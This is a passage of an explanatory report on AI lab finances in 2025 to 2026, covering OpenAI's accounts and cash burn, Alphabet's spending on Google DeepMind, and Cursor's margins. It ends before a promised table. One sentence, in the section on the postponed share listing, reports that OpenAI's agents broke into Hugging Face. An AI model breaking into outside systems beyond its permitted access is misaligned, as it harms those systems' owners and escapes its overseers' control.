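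Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) says the models found the proof on 18 October and a Lean version was ready the next day. The result implies two other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025, and the new proof covers every dimension.

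In November OpenAI turned to the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers constantly use to process sound, images and radio signals. For a signal with n samples, the standard method takes about n × log n steps. OpenAI proved that n × √(log n) is enough in the standard mathematical model of such calculations, and that no method can do better. For a million samples, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method would take less than a quarter of the steps if the constant factors left out of both formulas were the same, which they may not be. Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal* (2026) notes that this proof, too, has been checked in Lean.

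Anthropic had also reached this level. Four days before the Fourier proof, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and the Lean community certified it the next day. The results show how capable the models had become, but customers could get similar ability from a competitor.

### The accounts for 2025

In June 2026, Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gave figures from OpenAI's audited accounts. The *Financial Times* confirmed the figures, which are in billions of dollars.

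| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| Administration | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was 3.5 times as high as in 2024. According to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), this was well above the company's target of $10 billion. Costs grew more slowly than revenue, so the operating loss fell from $2.37 to $1.60 for each dollar of revenue. The total operating loss still more than doubled, and research alone cost more than the company's total revenue.

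Microsoft received $10.59 billion of the research spending. Zitron thinks most of this paid for training models. If he is right, the estimate of $9 billion for all of OpenAI's research compute in 2025 was too low.

The fivefold rise in marketing spending is harder to explain. Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI counts the cost of serving free users as marketing, since giving ChatGPT away is its main form of advertising. However, only $527 million of the marketing spending went to Microsoft, compared with more than $6 billion of the cost of revenue. Either OpenAI served free users largely on other companies' machines, or it recorded much of the cost of serving them under another category.

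OpenAI's headline loss of nearly $39 billion was much larger than its operating loss because of an accounting charge. Like the charge in Anthropic's accounts, it recorded a rise in the value of rights that investors could later convert into shares. The accounts treated those rights as a debt, which grew with OpenAI's valuation.

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | 20.92 |
| Rise in the value of investors' rights | 41.55 |
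| Interest and other items, a net gain | −2.12 |
| Net loss | 60.35 |
| Part belonging to other owners of OpenAI's subsidiaries | −21.82 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 38.53 |

The $21.82 billion is a normal deduction in the accounts of a group whose subsidiaries have outside part-owners. The parent company first reports all of its subsidiaries' losses, then deducts the share that falls on the other owners. Zitron describes the amount as costs that OpenAI removed, and says the meaning of a similar item in 2024 is unclear.

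The operating loss of $20.92 billion already excludes the accounting charge. Jacobs writes that the loss without the charge was closer to $8 billion, but that figure must also leave out about $13 billion of ordinary costs or assign them to somebody else. Jacobs is therefore wrong that it better reflects the underlying business. Subtracting the whole charge from the $60.35 billion loss leaves $18.8 billion. OpenAI's share of that would be $8 billion if the other owners bore about 57% of it, which is possible, but Jacobs doesn't itemise the figure.

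The figure is also close to OpenAI's earlier forecast, reported by Fortune (2025), of a $9 billion loss in 2025 on spending of $22 billion. Audited costs were $12 billion higher than the forecast spending. Perhaps OpenAI overspent, but the forecast may have left out non-cash costs, such as the roughly $6 billion in shares the company gave employees that year.

### A forecast that reaches 2030

OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). With employees' stock compensation included, the third-quarter loss was about $13.5 billion. Anthropic lost $0.6 billion that quarter on revenue of $17 billion. However, Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners as revenue,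 while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

A presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal shows how long it expected to go on spending more than it earned. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* gives the totals for 2026 to 2030:

$840 billion revenue − $856 billion compute and infrastructure − $262 billion other spending = −$278 billion

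Compute alone would cost slightly more than all the revenue. OpenAI expected revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, an average increase of 77% a year. Growth at that rate every year would produce only about $760 billion over the five years, so the forecast relies on faster growth in the early years. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reported in December that the company expected revenue to triple in 2027, to $105 billion.

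The $278 billion is the difference between two much larger sums, so it is very sensitive to both. If revenue came in 10% lower and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would need $362 billion from investors and lenders. A third less revenue would double the shortfall. OpenAI could cut spending, but not quickly where it has signed long contracts. PitchBook's main objection is that OpenAI has fixed obligations without fixed revenue.

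In February OpenAI had told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute by 2030, and July's figure was 43% higher. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that part of the increase may be a change of definition, because the later target included infrastructure as well as compute. She also notes that the forecast shortfall had shrunk from $305 billion in May. Partners such as Oracle pay for many of the buildings and chips before OpenAI begins to rent them, and that money does not appear in OpenAI's cash flow until the rent falls due.

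OpenAI has enough money to cover its expected cash burn through 2027. cash.ch's *ChatGPT-Gründer OpenAI will Umsatzsprung auf über 100 Milliarden Dollar* (2026) reports that the company had more than $100 billion in liquid funds at the end of September. CNA reports that it expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. If the five-year total still holds, OpenAI would burn another $193 billion from 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year, and would probably exhaust its present funds before the end of 2028.

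### Does a model pay for itself?

Altman and Amodei have both argued that losses like these are misleading, because each model brings in enough revenue to cover its own cost, and the company looks unprofitable only because it is spending more on the next one. Amodei gave an invented example in a 2025 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint. Figures are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Income from the last model | Cost of the next model | Company's result |
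|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | −8 |

Each finished model earns twice its cost, yet the company's losses grow roughly tenfold a year. In general,

company's result = (r − g) × cost of the last model

where r is the gross profit that a model earns for each dollar spent developing it, and g is how many times as much the next model costs. Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of serving customers. In Amodei's example, which ignores that cost, r is 2 and g is 10. If g fell to 1, the company would make a profit at once. He expects growth in spending to stop eventually, either because models can't become any larger or because they stop improving. In the second case the lab would lose what it had spent on the last one.

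The first two models in the example earn $1.1 billion between them after their development costs. If the $10 billion model then earned nothing, the loss would be about nine times that profit.

Epoch AI examined whether GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model from August to December 2025, earned back the cost of developing it. OpenAI made a gross profit of about $2 billion from serving customers in that period, but staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of it even before Microsoft took its share of revenue. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before the launch, so GPT-5 recovered at most 40% of that before its successor replaced it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months.

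Epoch AI admits that its choice of those four months was somewhat arbitrary. Some of the research will also help GPT-6 and later models, so the cost assigned to GPT-5 is too high. But GPT-5 also benefited from years of earlier work on reasoning, which Epoch AI left out of that cost.

The accounts allow a rougher test that avoids deciding which research belongs to which model. Suppose that each year's research pays off in the following year. OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 was $5.57 billion, or 0.713 times its research spending in 2024. Its research spending rose 2.456 times. The formula gives

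(0.713 − 2.456) × $7.81 billion ≈ −$13.6 billion

Adding $7.3 billion for marketing and administration gives the operating loss of $20.9 billion. OpenAI would have lost money in 2025 even if it had not increased its research spending, because r was below 1. If its revenue reaches $35 billion in 2026, as it most recently forecast, it would need to keep 55 cents of each dollar after paying to serve customers, compared with 43 cents in 2025, to earn back what it spent on research in 2025.

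The argument that each model pays for itself was therefore wrong for OpenAI in 2025, though Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026 suggest that it can be right. OpenAI had many more users than Anthropic, but most of them paid nothing, and it also spent heavily on marketing.

Even a lab with r well above 1 may not become as profitable as Amodei expects when spending levels off. If all the labs stopped improving their models at about the same time, their products would grow more alike and customers could demand lower prices. Amodei expects three to six companies to remain able to build frontier models. Epoch AI points out that profits are often high in markets with so few sellers, but six competitors may be enough to keep prices down.

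### The postponed share listing

In January 2026 OpenAI was preparing to list its shares in the last quarter of the year. It announced on 8 June that it had filed a confidential prospectus but had not chosen a date. On 11 September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that, given everything happening with safety, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to ...".

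Altman reasoned that OpenAI might soon have to act against its own commercial interests, for example by pausing development when a model reached a new level of ability. Such decisions are easier to make without public shareholders. Recent events gave grounds for this concern. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and days before the interview a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of recklessness.

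But OpenAI was discussing the delay before any of this happened. In June the *New York Times* reported that the company was leaning towards waiting until 2027 for financial reasons. Technology shares were volatile, and those of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, had fallen sharply after a record listing. Advisers said OpenAI could wait or accept a valuation below $1 trillion, and Altman called the lower valuation a "non-starter", according to Techzine. The Decoder also reported heavy losses and stalled growth in ChatGPT users.

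IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?* describes an earlier dispute in which OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly favoured going public in 2027 and Altman favoured the end of 2026. PitchBook thought investors would need several more quarters of results to judge whether the company could meet its obligations. According to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026), Friar told employees in August that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027.

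Safety therefore can't have been the original reason for waiting, but it may have influenced the final decision. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of Altman's interview, a costly step if the concern was only for show. But Anthropic had similar safety concerns and still listed its shares in November.

### The funding round of autumn 2026

In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand was weak, and the company lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. Investors sent the first $11 billion on 6 November. Six days later the total was $15 billion, according to a CNBC figure repeated in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar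 US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the round was still open on 1 December and that OpenAI had given investors more time to join. SoftBank, MGX and the venture capital firm Sequoia were among those expected to take part.

Some investors distrusted the company's figures. In early October they learned that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $50 billion. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) says this was nearly $20 billion less than OpenAI had told them a month earlier. One adviser to wealthy investors said none of their clients wanted to take part.

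Anthropic's listing also let them compare OpenAI with another company. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annual revenue, estimated as four times its third-quarter revenue. By the same measure, OpenAI at $1.25 trillion was worth 31 times its annual revenue, although it was losing far more money. OpenAI replied that its annualised revenue had grown by more than 70% during the quarter, its business sales had doubled, and 1.2 billion people used its products each week, nearly 100 million of them paying.

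OpenAI has $100 billion in liquid funds, so "serious financial trouble" is an exaggeration, and the lower valuation is still 47% above the one in March. But most of its earlier rounds since ChatGPT raised more than it asked for. OpenAI also plans to borrow, and lenders will probably charge it more because it has no rating from the main credit agencies.

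## Google DeepMind inside Alphabet, 2022 to 2026

Alphabet funds Google DeepMind, mostly from advertising profits, so the lab does not have to find its own investors as OpenAI does. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) put the group's free cash flow for 2025 at $73.3 billion. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion that year. But Alphabet's spending on AI grew so fast in 2026 that the company also began raising large sums from outside.

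### The merger with Google Brain

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had two laboratories training large language models, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London. Google merged them in April 2023 and put Hassabis in charge. Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, led work on the first joint models.

DeepMind states in its accounts that the purpose of its merger with Google Brain was to accelerate progress in AI. Pooling the two laboratories' chips for one large training run would have helped only a little, since doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4% under Kaplan's scaling law. The merger probably helped more by reducing duplicated research, because a frontier lab uses most of its research compute on experiments, and two labs with the same goal will repeat many of each other's.

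The merged laboratory's main project became Gemini, a family of general models. DeepMind's founders had still been negotiating for more independence two years earlier, but their laboratory was now responsible for what Alphabet calls "the frontier models that serve our businesses". Those businesses include Search and Google's cloud services. The laboratory also continued its work on science and robotics. In August 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the researchers behind the Atari program, succeeded Hassabis as head. Hassabis became the laboratory's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026).

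The laboratory also became more secretive. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022 gave the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and a formula that any competitor could use. Google's technical report on the first Gemini, in December 2023, did not give the size of the main models or the amount of training text. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the laboratory was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. Google had good commercial reasons for this, since it had published the Transformer in 2017 and OpenAI had built GPT on it.

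Google now publishes much more about safety than about methods. Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, has a 14-page model card and a 217-page report on safety and security. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz approves of that balance but finds the longer report frustrating because it often gives scores without enough information to interpret them.

### From the first Gemini to Gemini 4

Google announced that the largest version of the first Gemini scored 90.0% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. The comparison was unfair because Gemini had worked through each question 32 times, while GPT-4 was given five examples and answered once. Tested the same way as GPT-4, Gemini scored 83.7%. Gemini 1.5, announced in February 2024, had a clearer advantage because it could process up to a million tokens at once, enough for several long novels.

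Google had largely caught up by the end of 2025. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told investors in February 2026 that Google's models led the text and image-understanding rankings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Gemini 3 Pro was processing three times as many tokens a day as the model before it.

Google then lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic in the middle of 2026. On 21 July Google announced two models in its smaller, cheaper Flash series. The next day, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol the month before. When Google published its results for Argon in October, it compared the new model with Gemini 3.8 Flash and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that 3.5 Pro had never become its main large model.

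Pichai also said in July that Google had started training Gemini 4, its most ambitious run yet. Google released Argon, the first version, to the public in mid-October. Carbon followed on 28 October, Hydrogen soon afterwards and Neon on 18 November. Mowshowitz thought Argon was a substantial advance for Google, but not good enough to make him switch from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Carbon did better. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported that it topped an AI index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, but Google at first offered it only to selected cybersecurity experts. According to unwire.hk, Kavukcuoglu said that Neon balanced performance with cost and had brought record daily use of the Gemini app and of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, but he gave no numbers.

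The laboratory also adapts Gemini to control robots. It announced the first Gemini Robotics models in March 2025 and had reached version 2.5 by November 2026.

Google's models processed 7 billion tokens a minute for outside software in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly 32 billion a year later. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026. OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT is 1.2 billion weekly users, so ChatGPT's lead is larger than the difference between the two numbers.

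### The British company's accounts

The cost of Google DeepMind appears in three places, none of which has a complete figure. The narrowest source is the accounts of DeepMind Technologies, the British subsidiary, which are in millions of pounds.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | 1,527 | 1,325 |
| Administration expenses | 1,391 | 1,114 |
| Profit after tax | 113 | 174 |
| Dividend paid to its parent | 175 | 0 |

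As before, all of the subsidiary's turnover came from research fees charged to other Alphabet companies. Its expenses fell by £277 million in 2024 because those companies charged it less. Its profit still rose because the fees were 19% above expenses, up from 10% the year before. Neither change shows how much research the laboratory did.

Other Alphabet companies now employ the subsidiary's staff and charge it for their work. According to its accounts, the 2023 merger had no impact on its operations, so the accounts evidently do not cover the former Google Brain teams in California. The subsidiary's reported energy use averaged about 840 kilowatts in 2024 and, as in 2021, evidently excludes the data centres.

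Its expenses in 2024 were about $1.4 billion, at $1.28 to the pound. The total cost of Google DeepMind was many times that.

### Alphabet-level activities

The second figure is the loss on Alphabet-level activities, the line in Alphabet's accounts that includes general AI research. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists, as part of this loss, the pay of staff who develop the general models and the cost of the computing they use. The line also includes unrelated costs, such as fines, but Alphabet says it primarily reflects AI research.

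The loss was $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. It was $11.2 billion in the first half of 2026 and another $7.66 billion in the third quarter, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. The total for those nine months was $18.8 billion, more than in all of 2025.

OpenAI spent $7.8 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were spending similar amounts on general AI research, though the categories do not match exactly. This suggests that frontier research is expensive even for a lab with a rich owner.

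Alphabet-level activities leave out some of the cost of Gemini. When someone uses it in Search, or a business pays for it through Google's cloud service, those divisions presumably bear the cost of running the model. They presumably also pay the engineers who build products around the models.

The line also records the laboratory's computing at its cost to Alphabet, not the price a customer would pay. Google Cloud kept 36% of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. A laboratory renting machines at that margin would pay about 56% more than they cost to provide. While Google is short of machines, giving them to researchers also costs it the profit it could have made by renting them to customers.

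### Capital expenditure

Alphabet's capital expenditure rose from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025. In February 2026 the company planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year. By July it had raised the plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, about 60% of it for servers, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, said in February that the money would pay for Google DeepMind's frontier models, better Search and advertising, cloud customers' needs and the company's other businesses. She did not give the laboratory's share. Treating all $200 billion as the cost of Gemini would overstate that cost, and would be even more misleading than using the British accounts, which understate it.

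One purchase can produce three different figures. Suppose Alphabet buys $6 billion of servers, expects them to last six years and lets Google DeepMind use a third of them. Capital expenditure rises by $6 billion at once. Depreciation is $1 billion a year, and Google DeepMind's share, about $333 million, is reported under Alphabet-level activities along with a share of the electricity. The British subsidiary's accounts may show none of this. Adding the capital expenditure to the loss on Alphabet-level activities would count the laboratory's servers twice.

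### Advertising, chips and cloud customers

Alphabet gives Google DeepMind three advantages that OpenAI lacks. The first is a very profitable business that has little to do with selling AI models. Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, had an operating profit of $39.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about five times the loss on Alphabet-level activities. OpenAI had to rely on outside investors that autumn.

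Google also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, which it began using in its data centres in 2015. The first version had 65,536 multipliers in a 256-by-256 grid. The chip loads part of a model's parameters into the grid and passes data through it. Each multiplier adds its result to a running total and sends the total to the next multiplier. This lets the chip read a number from memory once and use it many times, which saves time and energy. Nvidia's newer GPUs also have special units for this kind of arithmetic, so the TPUs' technical advantage is no longer as clear.

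Designing its own chips saves a company money only if it needs an enormous number of them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a chip costs $10,000 to make and its supplier charges $35,000. A company that needs a million chips would pay the supplier $25 billion more than they cost to make, so it would save $20 billion by designing an equally good chip for $5 billion. A company that needs only 100,000 would pay the supplier $2.5 billion above cost, which is less than it would spend on the design. The example is simplified, since Google has to pay outside partners as well as its own designers.

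Google trained Argon on TPUs. It still buys GPUs from Nvidia, partly because cloud customers want them. In the second quarter of 2026, it began to book revenue from selling complete TPU systems for customers to install in their own buildings. Most of the revenue from contracts it had signed by then will arrive in 2027. Outside sales spread the cost of designing the chips over more units.

Pichai told investors that Google had cut the cost of serving each unit of Gemini's output by 78% during 2025. He attributed the cut to improved models, better use of machines and general efficiency, so the figure does not measure how much TPUs save.

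The third advantage is cloud customers, who help pay for the data centres. A laboratory needs much more computing during a large training run than afterwards, and a cloud company can rent out the capacity its researchers aren't using. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Its customers include rival labs such as Anthropic, in which Google owns a stake.

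But Google has little spare capacity to rent out now. Pichai said in February that he expected shortages throughout the year because customers, Google's own products and Google DeepMind all needed more capacity. Even with its own chips and data centres, the company has had to rent from others. In June it signed a short-term lease worth about $5.8 billion, and Ashkenazi warned in October that using other companies' cloud capacity would reduce profit margins.

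### When the cash ran short

In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital expenditure exceeded the cash generated by its operations for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. The shortfall grew in the third quarter. The table is in billions of dollars. Its third-quarter cash figures come from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

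| 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 45.8 | 39.1 | 42.3 |
| Capital expenditure | 35.7 | 44.9 | 51.4 |
| Free cash flow | 10.1 | −5.9 | −9.1 |
| Loss on Alphabet-level activities | 5.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 |

Two unusual items reduced Alphabet's free cash flow in the third quarter: a $5.2 billion European fine (IBTimes UK, *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*, 2026) and $3.2 billion put into inventory, which included TPU systems awaiting sale. Without them, free cash flow would have been about −$0.7 billion.

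Free cash flow will probably be much lower in the fourth quarter. Rijo calculates that Alphabet must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion to meet its plan for the year. If cash from operations stayed at $42.3 billion, free cash flow would fall to between −$21 billion and −$31 billion. Analysts expect it to remain negative until the quarter ending in September 2027.

Alphabet's reported profits are a poor guide to whether it can afford this. Its second-quarter net profit of $112 billion included a pre-tax gain of $99 billion from a rise in the value of its investments, mainly SpaceX and an unnamed private company. Alphabet could not spend that gain on servers without selling shares. In the third quarter its investments lost $8.7 billion, which reduced net profit but used no cash.

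In June 2026 Alphabet raised $49.6 billion by selling new shares, including $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. It sold another $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter. It also borrowed $56.2 billion in the first half of the year and $28.7 billion in the third quarter. The total, about $147 billion, is more than OpenAI raised in its record round in March. Alphabet spent $45.4 billion buying back its own shares in 2025 but bought back none in the first nine months of 2026.

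Less than half of the new money went to cover the cash shortfall, which was $15 billion over the two quarters. Alphabet had also bought Wiz, a security company, for $29.5 billion and invested in private businesses. At the end of September it held $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities. It was in no danger of running out of money, but it was preparing to spend much more.

*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has committed to $924.4 billion of future purchases and $130.5 billion of leases that have not started. Alphabet has also guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of payments for other companies' data centres and power equipment. The purchases and leases equal about two years of Alphabet's revenue at the third-quarter rate, while Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments equal more than 13 years of its revenue at the same quarter's rate. Alphabet is therefore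 better able than Anthropic to meet its commitments if demand for AI is lower than expected.

### What investors objected to

Alphabet's shares fell by about 10% after it published its third-quarter results on 28 October. Jeremy Saltsburg of Check Capital, quoted in CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*, worried that capital expenditure might reach $300 billion in 2027, now that free cash flow was negative. Ashkenazi had said only that capital expenditure would rise significantly.

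Dave Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors objected on more fundamental grounds, because he feared that AI was damaging the search business that pays for it. He wanted search revenue to grow faster, after its growth had slowed from 17% in the second quarter to 12%. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, explained that more people were using AI Mode, a conversational version of Search in which Google is still experimenting with advertisements.

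Pichai replied that AI was making people search more. He said queries were growing faster than at any time in five years, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Schindler said Google was deliberately improving AI Mode before adding more advertisements, as Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports. Google has taken a similar approach with its other products and has a good record of eventually making money from them.

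But advertisers pay for clicks, and growth in paid clicks on Search and other Google sites slowed from 13% in the first half of 2026 to 8% in the third quarter. People were apparently searching more often but clicking on fewer advertisements per search. Wagner's worry is reasonable, and the increase in queries alone is not enough to dismiss it.

Management has a stronger case in the cloud business. In the first half of 2026 Google Cloud's operating profit rose by $10.4 billion from a year earlier, while the loss on Alphabet-level activities grew by $4.8 billion. The extra profit from Cloud paid for the extra research more than twice over. However, because servers are depreciated over time, Cloud's profits do not yet reflect most of the recent spending on them. Also, some cloud customers rent machines to run models other than Gemini, and Google might have won their business without doing frontier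 research.

In February, an analyst asked Ashkenazi whether Alphabet had a target for free cash flow. She said the company considered its cash flow and financial health when deciding how much to invest, and described its process as highly rigorous, but named no target. Free cash flow turned negative in the quarter that began in April.

### Has AI sped up the research?

If AI could do much of the laboratory's research, Google might get more progress for the same money. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that Gemini was already helping to make its next version. The safety report on Argon, published the same week, found no significant overall speed-up in AI research.

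*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and looked at how its engineers worked. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes that engineers handed over entirely to an AI agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, but people still had to contribute to the other 88%. People also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had gone wrong.

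The laboratory also tracks Gemini's progress with an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 a month afterwards, a 30% increase in pace that was not statistically significant. Argon was above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power.

A laboratory can get most of its code from AI and still speed up very little, because writing code is only part of the work. If AI helps with a share p of the work and makes that part s times faster, then

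overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

If coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it three times faster, the whole project goes 1.25 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only 1.43 times as fast, because the researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next.

At the end of November Kavukcuoglu gave a different impression in an interview with the *Financial Times*, which Mint described in *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He named recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. He also said people would have to keep supervising the process. unwire.hk notes that he gave no figures for the effect.

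Both statements may be true. The October report covered work up to Argon, and Kavukcuoglu spoke after Google had released three more models. A 30% speed-up could also have been real but impossible to confirm with six months of data. Google had reasons both to overstate and to understate the speed-up, since faster progress reassures investors but raises concerns in a safety report. The October findings are still the better evidence, because they include measurements.

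Faster research would not necessarily cost less, because Argon also runs on chips. Vihan Jain, who leads the laboratory's work on self-improvement, wrote that the team responsible for Gemini's later training had begun asking for a quota of Argon's time instead of more chips.

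## Companies that build on the labs' models, 2023 to 2026

An applied company doesn't need its own data centre. It can start with a few engineers and an account with a lab, which charges by the token. The best-documented example is Cursor, a program for writing software, whose sales grew from nothing to an annual rate of $4 billion in just over three years. SpaceX bought it in August 2026 for $60 billion.

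The model is only part of what such a company sells. Cursor's founders started from VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's $60 billion Cursor AI deal* (2026). They added software that searches a customer's whole project and can change many files at once, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. A company selling to hospitals or law firms would add things such as links to patient records or court decisions, and sales staff who know how those customers buy.

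### A $20 subscription with $12 of model fees

Suppose a company charges $20 a month for a product, and the average customer uses 3 million tokens a month at an average price of $4 per million. The company pays the lab $12 and keeps $8, a gross margin of 40%. From that $8 it has to cover its own software, support, salaries and marketing.

Then the lab halves its price. If nothing else changed, the company would keep $14. But the customers now use the product for longer jobs, and their usage triples:

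9 million tokens × $2 per million = $18

The company keeps $2, a gross margin of 10%, although each token costs half as much as before. It would have kept its original $8 only if usage had no more than doubled. It would lose money on the average customer if that customer used more than 10 million tokens a month.

Usage can easily triple when customers start using agents. Tech Trenches' *The $50 Billion Utility* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner's estimate that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens as an ordinary question.

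Model fees also vary widely between customers. Of 100 subscribers, 90 might cost $5 each in model fees and the other ten $75 each, which still averages $12. The company makes $15 on each light user and loses $55 on each heavy one. If a competitor lures away the light users with a cheaper plan, the company is left with the customers it loses money on.

A company that builds on a lab's model can limit usage, charge customers by the token or move some of the work to a cheaper model. If it paid $18 a month for 9 million tokens and moved half of them to a model that cost a tenth as much, its monthly fees would fall to $9.90. Cursor has changed how it charges and found a cheaper model.

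### Cursor's revenue and margins

Four students who had met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, in 2022 and released Cursor in March 2023. Anysphere's annualised revenue passed $1 billion by the end of 2025. It reached $2 billion in February 2026, $3 billion in late April and $4 billion in late May, according to NDTV Profit's *SpaceX Expands AI Push With $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026). More than 3,000 customers were each paying at least $100,000 a year, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

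For much of this time Cursor probably lost money on every sale. Tech Trenches cites an estimate by the investment firm Foundamental that in mid-2025 Cursor had annualised revenue of $500 million and was paying Anthropic $650 million a year, a gross margin of −30% before any other cost. Foundamental is an outsider, but its estimate is more believable because Anthropic's two largest customers each paid Anthropic about $550 million in 2025.

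By April 2026 Cursor had a slightly positive gross margin. Sacra attributes this to Cursor's own model and to sending more requests to cheaper models. Cursor made money on large companies, which supplied about 60% of revenue, but still lost money on individual programmers, who paid $20 a month for the basic plan. Its overall gross margin would not have covered the salaries of its roughly 700 employees.

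Charging by usage improved Cursor's margin but lost it some goodwill. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) describes an IT consulting firm that had paid about $200,000 for 800 licences, or $21 a month per licence. At renewal, Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million for the same usage, or $156 a month per licence, and the firm negotiated the price down to $250,000. The drug company Sanofi faced a renewal price about five times the previous year's, and its chief digital officer said he might not renew because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was a better deal.

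The first quote was presumably closer to what the firm's usage cost Cursor. If so, Cursor's investors had been subsidizing the old price, and the firm managed to keep most of that subsidy for another year.

### Training on top of an open-weight model

In January 2026 Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, called an urgent all-staff meeting and said the company had to develop its own models, according to 鲍, in *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*. Cursor had released a first model, Composer, the previous autumn. Composer 2 followed in March.

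The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the prices, in dollars per million tokens, and the scores on CursorBench, a programming test that Cursor designed.

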